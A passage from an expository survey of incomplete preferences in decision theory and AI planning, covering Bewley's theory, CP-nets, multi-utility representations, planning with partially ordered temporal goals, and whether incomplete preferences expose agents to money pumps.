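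Bewley uses the idea to explain why people who disagree rarely bet with each other. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%, and Bob thinks it is between 50% and 80%. Because their ranges overlap, no odds are attractive to both of them under all the probabilities they take seriously. They would bet only if Bob's lowest probability were higher than Ann's highest.

### Telling incomparability from a tie

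Sam might have no preference between coffee and tea because they are tied. The small-improvement test, which the pyramids and the panda illustrated, can rule this out. Suppose a biscuit raises the coffee's enjoyment score to 3.2 and leaves its sleep score at 0. If coffee and tea were tied, Sam would have to prefer coffee with a biscuit to tea. But Sam still has no preference, because the biscuit doesn't improve Sam's sleep, so coffee and tea are incomparable. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an online essay, states the test in terms of permissible options, the ones an agent doesn't mind picking. If one of them can be improved and the same options remain permissible, the agent has a gap in its preferences.

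This test is conclusive only if Sam does not prefer the coffee with a biscuit. If Sam had preferred it, the drinks could still have been incomparable, because the biscuit might have been a large enough improvement to create a preference. The test also assumes that Sam notices the improvement.

Bewley points out that incomparability seems to disappear if you infer preferences only from choices. Someone who chooses coffee over tea will either accept or refuse a small bribe to switch, and you can read either response as a preference or a tie. He therefore treats preferences as explaining some choices but not others.

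The difference can show in whether an agent will swap what it already has. Suppose Sam always keeps the current drink unless offered something preferable. Sam refuses to swap coffee for tea and a biscuit, and also refuses to swap tea for coffee and a biscuit. Someone who found the drinks equally good would accept both swaps, unless swapping was more trouble than the biscuit was worth.

### Goals as preferences, other things equal

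AI planners have traditionally worked with goals, which are conditions that an outcome either meets or doesn't. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, ask what a goal implies about preferences. A goal can't mean that every outcome that meets it is better than every outcome that doesn't. For example, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas might get them and slip on a peel, or go without them and win the state lottery ten years later.

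This absolute reading also makes trade-offs impossible to express. Suppose the robot's goals are a hot drink and a quick one. If any hot drink is at least as good as any cold one, then a slow hot drink is at least as good as a quick cold one. If any quick drink is at least as good as any slow one, the reverse also holds, so the two are tied. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) prove in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that, with any number of independent goals, all outcomes that meet some goals and miss others are tied, whether they miss one or nearly all.

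Wellman and Doyle instead read a goal as a preference with other things equal, or *ceteris paribus*. A condition $g$ is a goal if

$$(g, r) \succsim (\text{not } g, r)$$

for every way $r$ of fixing everything else. With several goals, one outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every goal that the other meets and they are alike in all respects that the goals don't cover. A quick hot drink is then at least as good as a slow hot one or a quick cold one, but the goals don't rank the last two. If every combination of features is possible, this partial order contains exactly the comparisons on which all complete orders that respect the goals agree.

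Whether something counts as a goal depends on how you describe the outcomes. In one of Wellman and Doyle's examples, you prefer to wear a raincoat if you are out in the rain and prefer not to otherwise. If you describe outcomes by whether you wear the coat and whether you are in the rain, wearing a raincoat is not a goal. But you could choose other features, such as "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain". Holding that feature fixed also fixes whether you wear the coat in every dry outcome. The only comparisons left are those in the rain, where you prefer the coat, so wearing it becomes a goal. A better description might use the underlying goal of staying dry.

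This also causes trouble for planners that split goals into subgoals. You may want both a flight and a hotel, but prefer having neither to having only one of them. The combination is a goal although neither part is, so a planner that pursued the flight separately could leave you worse off.

### CP-nets

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, compactly records preferences that hold when all else is equal. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) represent each feature of an outcome as a node in a graph, with arrows from the features that affect preferences about it. Each node has a table that ranks its feature's values by preference for each combination of values of the features with arrows to it.

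Their first example has two features, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. With fish soup she prefers white wine, and with vegetable soup she prefers red. Each preference compares two dinners that differ in one feature, and together they give

$$\text{fish, white} \ \succ\ \text{fish, red} \ \succ\ \text{vegetable, red} \ \succ\ \text{vegetable, white}.$$

The first and last comparisons come from the wine table, and the middle one comes from the preference for fish soup. The order is complete even though the diner never said whether soup matters more than wine. Soup takes priority in the network because the preferred wine depends on it.

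Now suppose she prefers white wine with either soup. Fish soup with white wine is the best dinner, and vegetable soup with red is the worst. No chain of single improvements leads from fish soup with red wine to vegetable soup with white, or the reverse, so the network leaves them unranked. If the restaurant can't serve the best dinner, her stated preferences don't determine which of these two she should have.

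A CP-net can also show what goes wrong when you record a gap as a tie. Suppose the diner has no preference between the soups, but still wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. If you record the soups as tied, each wine is equally good with either soup, which gives

$$\text{fish, white} \ \succ\ \text{fish, red} \ \sim\ \text{vegetable, red} \ \succ\ \text{vegetable, white} \ \sim\ \text{fish, white}.$$

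The first dinner would have to be better than itself. Leaving the soups unranked removes the contradiction and leaves only the preferred wine for each soup.

Finding the best outcome is easy when the arrows don't form a cycle. The planner goes through the features in the order of the arrows and gives each its best value, given the values already chosen. If the restaurant has run out of fish soup, the planner fixes vegetable soup and then picks red wine. This takes time proportional to the number of features. Comparing two outcomes can be much harder. The problem is NP-hard (*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, 2009), so probably no algorithm solves every case quickly. CP-nets also cover only outcomes that are certain, so an agent can't use them to rank gambles.

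### One order, many utility functions

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) uses a single utility function to represent preferences over lotteries, without assuming that the agent can compare every pair. If the agent prefers $p$ to $q$, then $p$ has higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent between them, their expected utilities are equal. But $p$ can also have higher expected utility when the two are incomparable, so you can't recover the agent's preferences from the function.

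Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recover the whole order by using a set $\mathcal U$ of utility functions:

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ \ge\ \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \quad \text{for every } u \in \mathcal U.$$

One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set agrees. If the functions disagree, the lotteries are incomparable. For a finite set of outcomes, such a set exists if and only if a preference order on lotteries meets two conditions:

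- Independence, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- Continuity: if $p_n \succsim q_n$ for every $n$, and the two sequences of lotteries approach $p$ and $q$, then $p \succsim q$.

This version of continuity replaces the one in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which is too strong for partial orders. Suppose three options have utility pairs (1, 1), (0.5, 0.7) and (0, 0). The second option lies between the other two, but no mixture of them is exactly as good as it, because every such mixture has two equal utilities. The new condition still excludes the robot that refuses any risk of scalding Sam. That robot prefers black coffee to cappuccino with a scalding risk of one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on, but in the limit, where the risk is zero, it prefers cappuccino.

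The idea behind the proof is geometric. Independence means that only the differences between two lotteries' probabilities matter, so each judgment that $p$ is at least as good as $q$ corresponds to a direction $p - q$. These directions form a convex cone, and continuity makes the cone closed. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to a utility function whose expected value doesn't fall when the lottery changes in any of those directions.

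For example, in the choice between left and right from the beginning, let $u_1$ be 1 if the outcome is at least neutral and 0 if it is bad, and let $u_2$ be 1 only if the outcome is good. Going left scores (1, 0) and going right scores (0.5, 0.5), so the two are incomparable. Each patient's utility function is a weighted sum of $u_1$ and $u_2$. The healthy patient puts nearly all the weight on $u_1$, because for them the step from bad to neutral is the difference between death and health, while the dying patient puts nearly all of it on $u_2$.

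More than one set of utility functions can represent the same order. The order stays the same if you multiply any function in the set by a positive number or add a constant to it. It also stays the same if you include sums of the functions with positive weights, because when all the functions agree on a comparison, so does any such sum. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same order exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone after you add all the constant functions to each. When each set contains a single function, this is the familiar result that the function is unique up to positive scaling and shifting.

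The scales of different functions are therefore unrelated. You could multiply every sleep score by 100 without changing any of Sam's preferences, so it is meaningless to say that coffee gains more in enjoyment than it loses in sleep.

The theorem also covers infinitely many outcomes if they form a compact metric space, such as the amounts of money between 0 and 1. It can fail in more general settings. McCarthy and colleagues show that if a space of options has uncountably many dimensions, some order on it satisfies independence and a common continuity condition but cannot be represented by any such set of utility functions.

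If the agent's beliefs are imprecise but its tastes are complete, Bewley's theorem gives a single utility function and a set of probability distributions. If its tastes are also incomplete, the representation needs a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. *The shape of incomplete preferences* derives such a representation, in which the utilities may depend on the state of the world.

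### Order dimension and subagents

An order's dimension is the smallest number of scores for which one option is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on all of them. John Wentworth illustrates this with pizza in the online essay *Why Subagents?*. His agent prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either alone. It keeps whichever it has when offered a trade between pepperoni and mushroom.

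A single score would rank or tie pepperoni and mushroom, but two scores are enough to represent the order. Plain cheese gets (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1), so the order has dimension 2.

With $n$ toppings, all of them welcome and none comparable with any combination of the others, the dimension is $n$. One score per topping is enough. Fewer won't do, because a pizza with only topping $i$ is incomparable to one with everything except $i$, so some score $u$ must put the first above the second. If $u$ also did this for another topping $j$, then $u(\text{only } i) > u(\text{all but } i) \ge u(\text{only } j) > u(\text{all but } j) \ge u(\text{only } i)$, which is a contradiction. Each topping therefore needs its own score. The same argument applies to Wellman and Doyle's goals.

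Wentworth reads each score as the utility function of a subagent on a committee. One member of the pizza committee wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and the committee changes its pizza order only if neither member is worse off. He argues that this could describe real systems whose preferences depend on their history. A market, for example, has no utility function in general because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. No trader will give up wealth for nothing, so the market can't have a preference between two distributions of wealth.

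As with a single utility function, the mathematics shows only that the agent behaves as if it had such a committee, not that the parts exist inside it. Wentworth's argument also doesn't cover uncertain outcomes, and he calls extending it to them a wide-open problem. Dubra and colleagues' theorem provides a committee of expected-utility maximisers, but it assumes independence and continuity, whereas Wentworth wants to derive the committee from the fact that an agent doesn't waste resources. He revised his view of subagents in a later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, whose alternative title is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

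Order dimension can also understate how many utility functions an agent needs for lotteries. The outcomes bad, neutral and good are completely ranked, so their order has dimension 1, but the choice between left and right needed two functions.

### Choosing when nothing is best

When no option is at least as good as all the others, three common rules are to take any undominated option, to take an option that is best under at least one utility function in the set, and to keep the status quo unless another option is strictly preferred to it.

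Suppose Sam has a glass of water, which scores 0.5 for both enjoyment and sleep, and the robot can replace it:

| Drink | Enjoyment | Sleep | Undominated | Best under some utility function | Preferred to water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 3 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Camomile tea | 0 | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Decaf | 1 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Water | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | no | – |

Decaf is undominated because coffee is worse for sleep and tea is less enjoyable, but it is not the best choice under any weighting. If enjoyment has weight $w$ and sleep has weight $1-w$, coffee scores $3w$, tea scores $3(1-w)$ and decaf scores 1. Either coffee or tea always scores at least 1.5. The status-quo rule nevertheless recommends decaf, because it is the only drink better than water on both counts.

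The second rule has to use the weighted sums as well as the original functions. If decaf scored (2, 2), it would be best at equal weights, although it comes first on neither enjoyment nor sleep. A rule that used only the two original functions would exclude it, and the recommendation would then depend on which of several equivalent sets of functions you wrote down. The weights must also all be positive. If all the weight were on enjoyment, an ordinary coffee at (3, 0) would tie for best with a gentler one at (3, 1), even though the gentler one dominates it.

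The disagreement over decaf disappears if the robot can choose by tossing a coin. An even chance of coffee or tea has expected scores of (1.5, 1.5), so decaf is dominated. When an agent has finitely many options and can randomize among them with any probabilities, every undominated lottery is best under some positive weights, so the first two rules coincide.

Without a coin, the choice of rule should depend on where the gap comes from. If Sam has weights that the robot hasn't learned, the robot has a good reason to exclude decaf, because Sam would prefer one of the other drinks whatever the weights are. If Sam has no weights, this argument fails, and decaf seems a reasonable compromise.

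A cautious planner might instead compare the drinks by their worst scores, which also favours decaf. But that result depends on arbitrary scales. Adding 5 to every sleep score changes none of Sam's preferences, yet it gives coffee the best worst score. An agent with one utility function and a set of probability distributions avoids this problem, because all its expected values are on the same scale. Bewley discusses preferences that rank options by their worst expected value in this way, which Gilboa and Schmeidler characterised in 1989. These preferences are complete, so they leave no pair of options unranked.

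Bewley defends the status-quo rule, which he calls inertia. He argues that it protects an agent with incomplete preferences from money pumps, but he grants that rationality doesn't require it. The rule also needs a definition of the status quo, which isn't obvious for a planner that chooses a plan for its whole life at the start. In one of his versions, the status quo is the plan the agent already has when an option appears that it had assigned probability zero. The agent keeps that plan unless using the new option would be strictly better.

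## Computing a plan from a partial order when outcomes are uncertain

Sam's drinks had fixed scores, so the robot could compare them one by one. A planner compares policies, and when chance is involved, a single policy can lead to many trajectories. The case without chance is simpler because each plan leads to only one trajectory.

### Plans with a single trajectory

If every action has a known result, choosing a plan means choosing a trajectory. *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2006) introduced a language for preferences over trajectories. These temporal preferences can concern what happens along the way as well as the final state.

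In the paper's example, Claire is hungry and wants to be at home and fed. She can cook, order a takeaway or go to a restaurant. Formulas describe properties of a whole trajectory, such as "at some point Claire eats pizza" or "Claire never eats Chinese food". Claire lists alternatives from best to worst and gives each a value, where 0 is ideal and 1 is worst. For food, she gives pizza 0, spaghetti 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. For waiting time, she gives takeaway 0, cooking with ingredients she already has 0.2, a restaurant 0.7, and cooking after a trip to the shops 0.9. A trajectory gets the value of the first alternative on the list that it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none.

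Suppose Claire cooks crêpes with ingredients she already has. This trajectory scores 0.5 for food and 0.2 for waiting, where lower is better. If she wants to satisfy both preferences, its combined value is the worse score, 0.5. If satisfying either is enough, its value is the better score, 0.2. She can also add the scores, or put one preference first and use the other to break ties.

Their planner, PPLAN, builds plans one action at a time. After each action, it rewrites the formulas to describe only what still has to happen, and works out the best value the partial plan could still reach. If Claire has eaten crêpes, she could still eat pizza later, so the best possible food value is 0. If she has eaten Chinese food, nothing she does later can satisfy "never eats Chinese food". PPLAN always extends the partial plan with the best estimated value. This estimate is never worse than the value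 the plan can actually reach, so the first complete plan PPLAN selects is optimal within the limit on plan length. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) proves the algorithm correct and extends the language to preferences about complex actions, which are small programs made of simpler actions.

This language makes any two plans comparable. Bienvenu and colleagues added the values because Son and Pontelli's earlier language only ranked the alternatives, which left many plans incomparable. But the values need a common scale. Pizza at a restaurant scores 0 for food and 0.7 for waiting, so its combined value is 0.7 and it ranks below the crêpes. If Claire had given crêpes 0.8, her ranking of foods would be the same, but the restaurant pizza would rank above the crêpes. Someone with no rate for trading food against waiting can't supply such numbers.

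When actions have certain results, a planner can use a partial order of trajectories directly by looking for an undominated one. If the results are uncertain, it also needs a way to extend that order to probability distributions over trajectories.

### Temporal goals and the preference automaton

*Preference-based probabilistic planning with partially-ordered temporal goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2026) provides a method for computing a plan from a partial order when outcomes are uncertain. Its example is a robot bee that pollinates flowers in a garden and has four goals. The best is $p_1$, the worst is $p_4$, and $p_2$ and $p_3$ are in between and incomparable with each other. The robot achieves $p_1$ by pollinating tulips and then daisies, and $p_2$ by pollinating orchids and then daisies. It can achieve $p_3$ on the way to $p_1$, and it is left with $p_4$ if it achieves none of the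 others.

The user writes each goal as a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a logic for describing finite sequences of events. Its operators include "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" (written $\Diamond$). For example, $\Diamond(t \wedge \Diamond d)$ means that the robot eventually pollinates tulips, and pollinates daisies at the same time or later.

A trajectory may satisfy several goals, and only the best of them count. Let $\mathrm{MP}(w)$ be the goals that trajectory $w$ satisfies, leaving out any that rank below another goal it satisfies. Then $w_1 \succsim w_2$ if every goal in $\mathrm{MP}(w_1)$ is at least as good as some goal in $\mathrm{MP}(w_2)$.

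Suppose two goals are incomparable, and one trajectory achieves only the first while another achieves both. Oddly, the first trajectory is strictly better under this rule, because the second goal is not at least as good as anything the first trajectory achieved. A user who wants both must list "both" as a separate goal and rank it above the other two. The problem does not arise in the garden because no trajectory there has two incomparable best goals.

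To compare trajectories mechanically, Rahmani and colleagues turn the formulas into automata. A finite automaton reads a sequence one event at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Each goal has an automaton that finishes in an accepting state exactly when the sequence satisfies the goal. Running the automata in parallel gives a combined state that shows which goals the trajectory has satisfied so far.

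The algorithm puts combined states with the same best goals into one group, then draws an arrow from each group to every better one. The result is a preference automaton. Two trajectories are tied if they finish in the same group. If a path leads from one trajectory's group to the other's, the second trajectory is better. If no path leads either way, they are incomparable. The garden's automaton has six states in four groups, one group for each goal.

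The planner then combines this automaton with a model of the garden, a Markov decision process in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state of the combined model is a pair $(s, q)$, where $s$ describes the garden and the robot, and $q$ is the state of the automaton. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, the automaton updates $q$ based on what is true in $s'$. The pair contains everything about the past that matters to the preferences, so a policy can depend on the current pair alone.

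### Three ways to compare distributions

Each policy now gives a probability of finishing in each group. With a complete ranking, first-order stochastic dominance compares the chances of getting each outcome or a better one. For partial orders, Rahmani and colleagues use three versions of this idea from order theory, all of which compare the probabilities of certain sets of outcomes. A set is increasing if, for each outcome in it, it also contains every outcome at least as good.

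- The strong order uses every increasing set.
- The weak order uses, for each outcome $x$, the set of outcomes at least as good as $x$.
- The weak* order uses, for each outcome $x$, the set that remains after removing $x$ and everything that $x$ is at least as good as.

One policy dominates another if it gives every set in the chosen collection at least as high a probability, and at least one set a higher probability. The weak order therefore compares the chances of doing at least as well as $x$, while the weak* order compares the chances of avoiding $x$ and everything ranked below it. If the ranking is complete, all three orders agree.

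They can disagree completely in the garden. Suppose policy A achieves $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and policy B achieves them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Set of outcomes | A | B | Orders that use the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0.3 | 0.2 | strong, weak |
| $p_1$ or $p_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | strong, weak, weak* |
| $p_1$ or $p_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | strong, weak, weak* |
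| $p_1$, $p_2$ or $p_3$ | 0.7 | 0.8 | strong, weak* |

A dominates B under the weak order because it has a better chance of the best outcome. B dominates A under the weak* order because it has a better chance of avoiding the worst. Neither dominates the other under the strong order.

Utility functions show where the disagreement comes from. For any utility function $u$, the expected utility of A minus that of B is

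$$0.1\,\bigl(u(p_1) + u(p_4) - u(p_2) - u(p_3)\bigr).$$

If $u(p_4) = 0$, A is better exactly when $p_1$ is worth more than $p_2$ and $p_3$ together. The user's ranking doesn't determine whether this is true.

The weak order settles this with the assumption that $p_1$ is worth at least as much as $p_2$ and $p_3$ together. If the three sets have weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, and each outcome is worth the total weight of the sets that contain it, then $p_2$ is worth $b$, $p_3$ is worth $c$, and $p_1$ is worth $a+b+c$. For the weak* order, the same calculation makes $p_1$ worth no more than $p_2$ and $p_3$ together.

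The strong order adds no such assumption. Any utility function that respects the ranking is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions that equal 1 on an increasing set and 0 elsewhere. So one policy does at least as well as another on every increasing set exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every such utility function. This is a case of the representation by Dubra and colleagues, with the largest set of utility functions that the ranking allows.

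Rahmani and colleagues treat the choice among the three orders as an input to the planning problem. The strong order seems the right default if the user has provided only the ranking, but it can require far more sets than the other two. With ten mutually incomparable outcomes between a best and a worst one, the strong order uses 1,024 sets, not counting the empty set and the set of all outcomes. The weak and weak* orders use 11 each.

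### From a partial order to several objectives

Each set in the chosen order gives one objective, which is to maximize the probability of finishing in that set. Under the weak order, the garden has three objectives, and policy A scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.5). A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Rahmani and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal policy in the combined model gives an undominated policy in the original problem. The proof mostly consists of checking that the translation preserves probabilities, because the objectives are the same quantities that define the order.

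An ordinary planner can find such a policy once each objective has a weight. A run that finishes in state $x$ earns the total weight of the sets that contain $x$. For every other state, the planner computes

$$V(x) = \max_{a} \sum_{x'} T(x, a, x')\, V(x'),$$

where $T(x,a,x')$ is the probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$ after action $a$. If all the weights are positive, no policy can dominate the result, because a dominating policy would have a higher weighted sum.

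The weights reintroduce a utility function. With equal weights under the weak order, $p_1$ is worth three times as much as $p_2$ or $p_3$, because it belongs to three sets and each of the others belongs to only one. The partial order limits which utility functions the planner may use, but someone still has to choose one, or choose among the policies they produce.

### The robot bee

Rahmani and colleagues tested the method in a simulated garden. The robot's battery lasts 12 steps, and $p_1$ takes at least 12 steps, so any delay rules it out. A bird moves randomly around one part of the garden, and the robot must stop and hide while the bird is in its cell. The robot also can't pollinate in the rain. The chance of rain starts at 20% and rises by 20 percentage points a step until rain begins. The chance that the rain stops then rises in the same way.

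The model of the garden had 10,460 states, and combining it with the automaton gave 36,649 states. The combined model had 946,467 possible transitions when the robot always moved where it intended, and 2,628,508 transitions when it reached the intended cell 70% of the time. Building the two models took about five seconds in each case.

For each of the three orders, Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights and computed a policy for each set. As the theorem implies, no policy dominated another from the same batch. The policies still differed greatly. Under the weak order, one achieved $p_1$ with probability 0.11 and $p_2$ with probability 0.69, while another achieved $p_1$ with probability 0.24 and $p_3$ with probability 0.74. Even a weight of 0.74 on $p_1$ alone didn't raise its probability above about 0.24, because the bird and the rain usually delayed the robot by at least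 one step.

Unreliable movement changed the robot's plan. With equal weights and reliable movement, all three orders led to the same probabilities: 0.241 for $p_1$, 0.053 for $p_2$, 0.699 for $p_3$ and 0.007 for $p_4$. The robot could reach $p_3$ in seven steps and then try for $p_1$. With unreliable movement, this route became much less likely to succeed, and the robot mostly went for $p_2$ instead:

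| Order | Worth of $p_1$ relative to $p_2$ or $p_3$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3 times | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Strong | 2 times | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weak* | 1.5 times | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The values in the second column come from counting the sets that contain each outcome, and they explain the pattern in the other columns. The robot takes less risk to reach $p_1$ when $p_1$ is worth less relative to $p_2$ and $p_3$. Equal weights are not neutral, because they mean something different under each order.

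### Why undominated choices do not add up to an undominated plan

With a partial order, working backwards through the problem and picking any undominated action at each point can fail to produce an optimal policy. Picking a best action at each point does produce one if the order is complete and satisfies weak independence.

Suppose Sam sends the robot to buy a drink from one of two cafés. Only one of them is open, and each is equally likely to be the one. Drinks have scores for enjoyment and sleep, and Sam still has no rate for trading one against the other. The first café sells an excellent coffee that scores (4, 0) and a weak camomile tea that scores (0, 1). The second sells a poor coffee that scores (1, 0) and a strong camomile tea that scores (0, 4). Neither drink dominates the other at either café. The robot has four policies:

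| At the first café | At the second café | Average score | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee (4, 0) | coffee (1, 0) | (2.5, 0) | yes |
| coffee (4, 0) | tea (0, 4) | (2, 2) | yes |
| tea (0, 1) | coffee (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | no |
| tea (0, 1) | tea (0, 4) | (0, 2.5) | yes |

A robot that picks any undominated drink at each café might choose the weak tea at the first and the poor coffee at the second. Its average score is (0.5, 0.5), which is worse on both counts than the (2, 2) it could have had.

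Sam's preferences satisfy independence, so the cause is their incompleteness. Switching from the weak tea to the excellent coffee gains 4 in enjoyment but loses 1 in sleep. Switching from the poor coffee to the strong tea loses 1 in enjoyment but gains 4 in sleep. Neither switch alone is an improvement for Sam, because each lowers one score. But each switch matters half the time, so making both gains 1.5 on each score on average.

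The planner must therefore select among whole policies, but it can still discard some options early. If the first café also sold a stale coffee that scored (3, 0), no undominated policy would include it, because replacing it with the excellent coffee would improve the average. A planner can work backwards, keeping every undominated score at each point and combining these sets of scores at the point before.

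These sets can become very large. With 20 possible cafés and two undominated drinks at each, there are over a million combinations, not counting policies that choose at random. A planner can discard any dominated combinations, but the number that remain can still grow exponentially. Rahmani and colleagues say that computing every Pareto-optimal policy is generally infeasible, so a planner has to compute only some of them or an approximation.

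Using the same weights everywhere avoids both the bad combination and most of the computation. The robot would choose the weak tea only if sleep had at least four times the weight of enjoyment, and the poor coffee only if enjoyment had at least four times the weight of sleep. No single pair of positive weights meets both conditions. Without fixed weights, the robot has to coordinate its choices another way, by remembering which policy it selected, because Sam's preferences between the two drinks at the first café don't exclude the weak tea.

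The size of the automaton adds to the computation, because the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Ten goals whose automata have five states each could produce nearly ten million combined states, and the planner pairs these with the states of the world.

### Planning for improvements instead of probabilities

Some methods avoid trade-offs between probabilities by considering only whether an outcome is possible or certain. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) applies this approach to incomplete preferences over temporal goals. The agent starts from an outcome it can already achieve and looks for a strategy that leads to a better one, either with positive probability or with probability one.

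A second paper, *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives* (2022), defines an improvement by comparing different stages of the same run, so an agent can guarantee an improvement without guaranteeing any particular goal. In a toy example, one action is certain to reach one of two goals, but chance determines which. Similarly, if the robot bee had achieved only $p_4$ and some action always led to either $p_2$ or $p_3$, it could guarantee something better than $p_4$, but not which of the two. The method finds such strategies by building a new decision process that tracks improvements and then looking for a way to reach one.

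Checking only whether a policy achieves each goal with positive probability is simpler than searching for Pareto-optimal policies, but it loses a lot of information. It doesn't distinguish policy A from policy B, since both achieve every goal in the garden with positive probability, or a 24% chance of $p_1$ from a 0.8% chance. Requiring certainty is too strict, since the robot would never try for $p_1$, which it can't guarantee.

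When nobody knows the probabilities of outcomes, it is more natural to plan without them. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) studies agents that know the possible results of each action but not how likely they are. Their goals form a hierarchy of increasingly difficult objectives, so any two can be compared. The work builds on best-effort strategies for a single goal, which guarantee the goal if any strategy can and otherwise do nothing that needlessly prevents it. A best-effort strategy always exists, even when no strategy can guarantee the goal.

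An opponent makes the problem harder, because the agent no longer controls all the choices. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences*, study games without chance in which two players take turns. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can benefit by changing only their own. If a player's preferences are incomplete, a change that leads to an incomparable outcome is not a benefit. A pair of strategies can therefore be an equilibrium even if neither player's outcome is at least as good as every alternative.

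Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) add chance to these games and give the two players opposite preferences. They look for strategies that are certain to achieve a result whatever the opponent does, and where no other strategy can guarantee a better one. They give each outcome a single number, its rank, which avoids the heavy computation of solving a game with several objectives. The computation their algorithm needs grows only quadratically with the size of the game.

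The ranks do not capture the whole partial order, however. Like Aumann's single utility function, they can put one outcome above another even when the two are incomparable.

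## Whether incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses

At the two cafés, the robot could make two acceptable choices that together formed a dominated plan. A money pump is a series of trades that can exploit the same weakness. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, capable agents will have complete preferences, because agents with incomplete preferences will lose things they could have kept. Whether agents with incomplete preferences do incur such losses depends on how they choose between incomparable options.

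### Two money pumps

Three of Sam's evening drinks are enough to build both pumps. Sam prefers coffee with a biscuit (3.2 for enjoyment, 0 for sleep) to plain coffee (3, 0). Camomile tea (0, 3) is incomparable to both.

In the first pump, the robot has coffee with a biscuit (A) and can swap it for tea (B). If it accepts, it can then swap the tea for plain coffee (A−). Sam's preferences don't rule out either swap, so the robot may accept both. If it does, it ends up with plain coffee, although it could have kept the biscuit.

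The robot can avoid this by following Bewley's inertia rule, which allows a swap only for something strictly preferred. But the rule fails in the second pump, where the robot starts with plain coffee (A) and can swap it for tea (B). If it accepts, it can then swap the tea for coffee with a biscuit (A+). The rule makes it refuse the tea, so it never gets the biscuit.

Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires the agent in a money-pump argument to know all the offers in advance, since an agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational. The book also distinguishes myopic agents from naive ones. A myopic agent treats each choice as the only one it will make. A naive agent compares all the plans still available and starts on an acceptable one, without considering whether it will later abandon that plan.

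Naive planning solves the second pump. The robot sees that keeping the plain coffee is worse than ending up with coffee and a biscuit, so it accepts the tea. In the first pump, it sees that ending up with plain coffee is worse than keeping what it has, so it plans to swap for tea and stop. But once it has the tea, coffee with a biscuit is no longer available. Only tea and plain coffee are left, and the robot may take either. To avoid both losses, it must also remember what it gave up:

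| How the robot chooses | First pump: A, then B, then A− | Second pump: A, then B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or refuses any swap between incomparable drinks | may end with A− | may keep A |
| Swaps only for a strict improvement | keeps A | keeps A |
| Replans at each step and ignores the past | may end with A− | ends with B or A+ |
| Plans ahead and takes nothing worse than a drink it gave up | ends with A or B | ends with B or A+ |

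A myopic robot with complete preferences could also miss the biscuit in the second pump. If it ranked plain coffee just above tea, it would refuse the tea.

Unlike the pumps for cyclic preferences, the first pump doesn't force the agent to lose. In Gustafsson's pump for cyclic preferences, an agent with foresight prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also prefers A− (A minus a payment) to B. It starts with A and can take A− at once. If it refuses, it can take B, and if it refuses that too, it can choose between C and A. It would take C at the last step, so at the step before it would take B, which it prefers to C. Its first choice is therefore effectively between A− and B, and it takes A−. Its preferences determine every step, and it ends up paying for A, which it could have kept for free.

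One attempt to show that an agent with incomplete preferences must take the loss adds a principle of precaution, which requires the agent to avoid a later choice that could leave it worse off and could not leave it better off. But the robot can safely accept the tea if it then refuses the plain coffee, which it can choose to do.

### What the theorems say about losses

Arguments for complete preferences often rely on "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent pursues dominated plans unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. If capable agents don't pursue dominated plans, it would follow that they behave like expected-utility maximisers.

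The theorems people usually cite don't show that incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes which preferences an expected-utility function can represent, but not that an agent with other preferences loses anything. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. If the agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, someone can offer it bets that together are certain to lose money.

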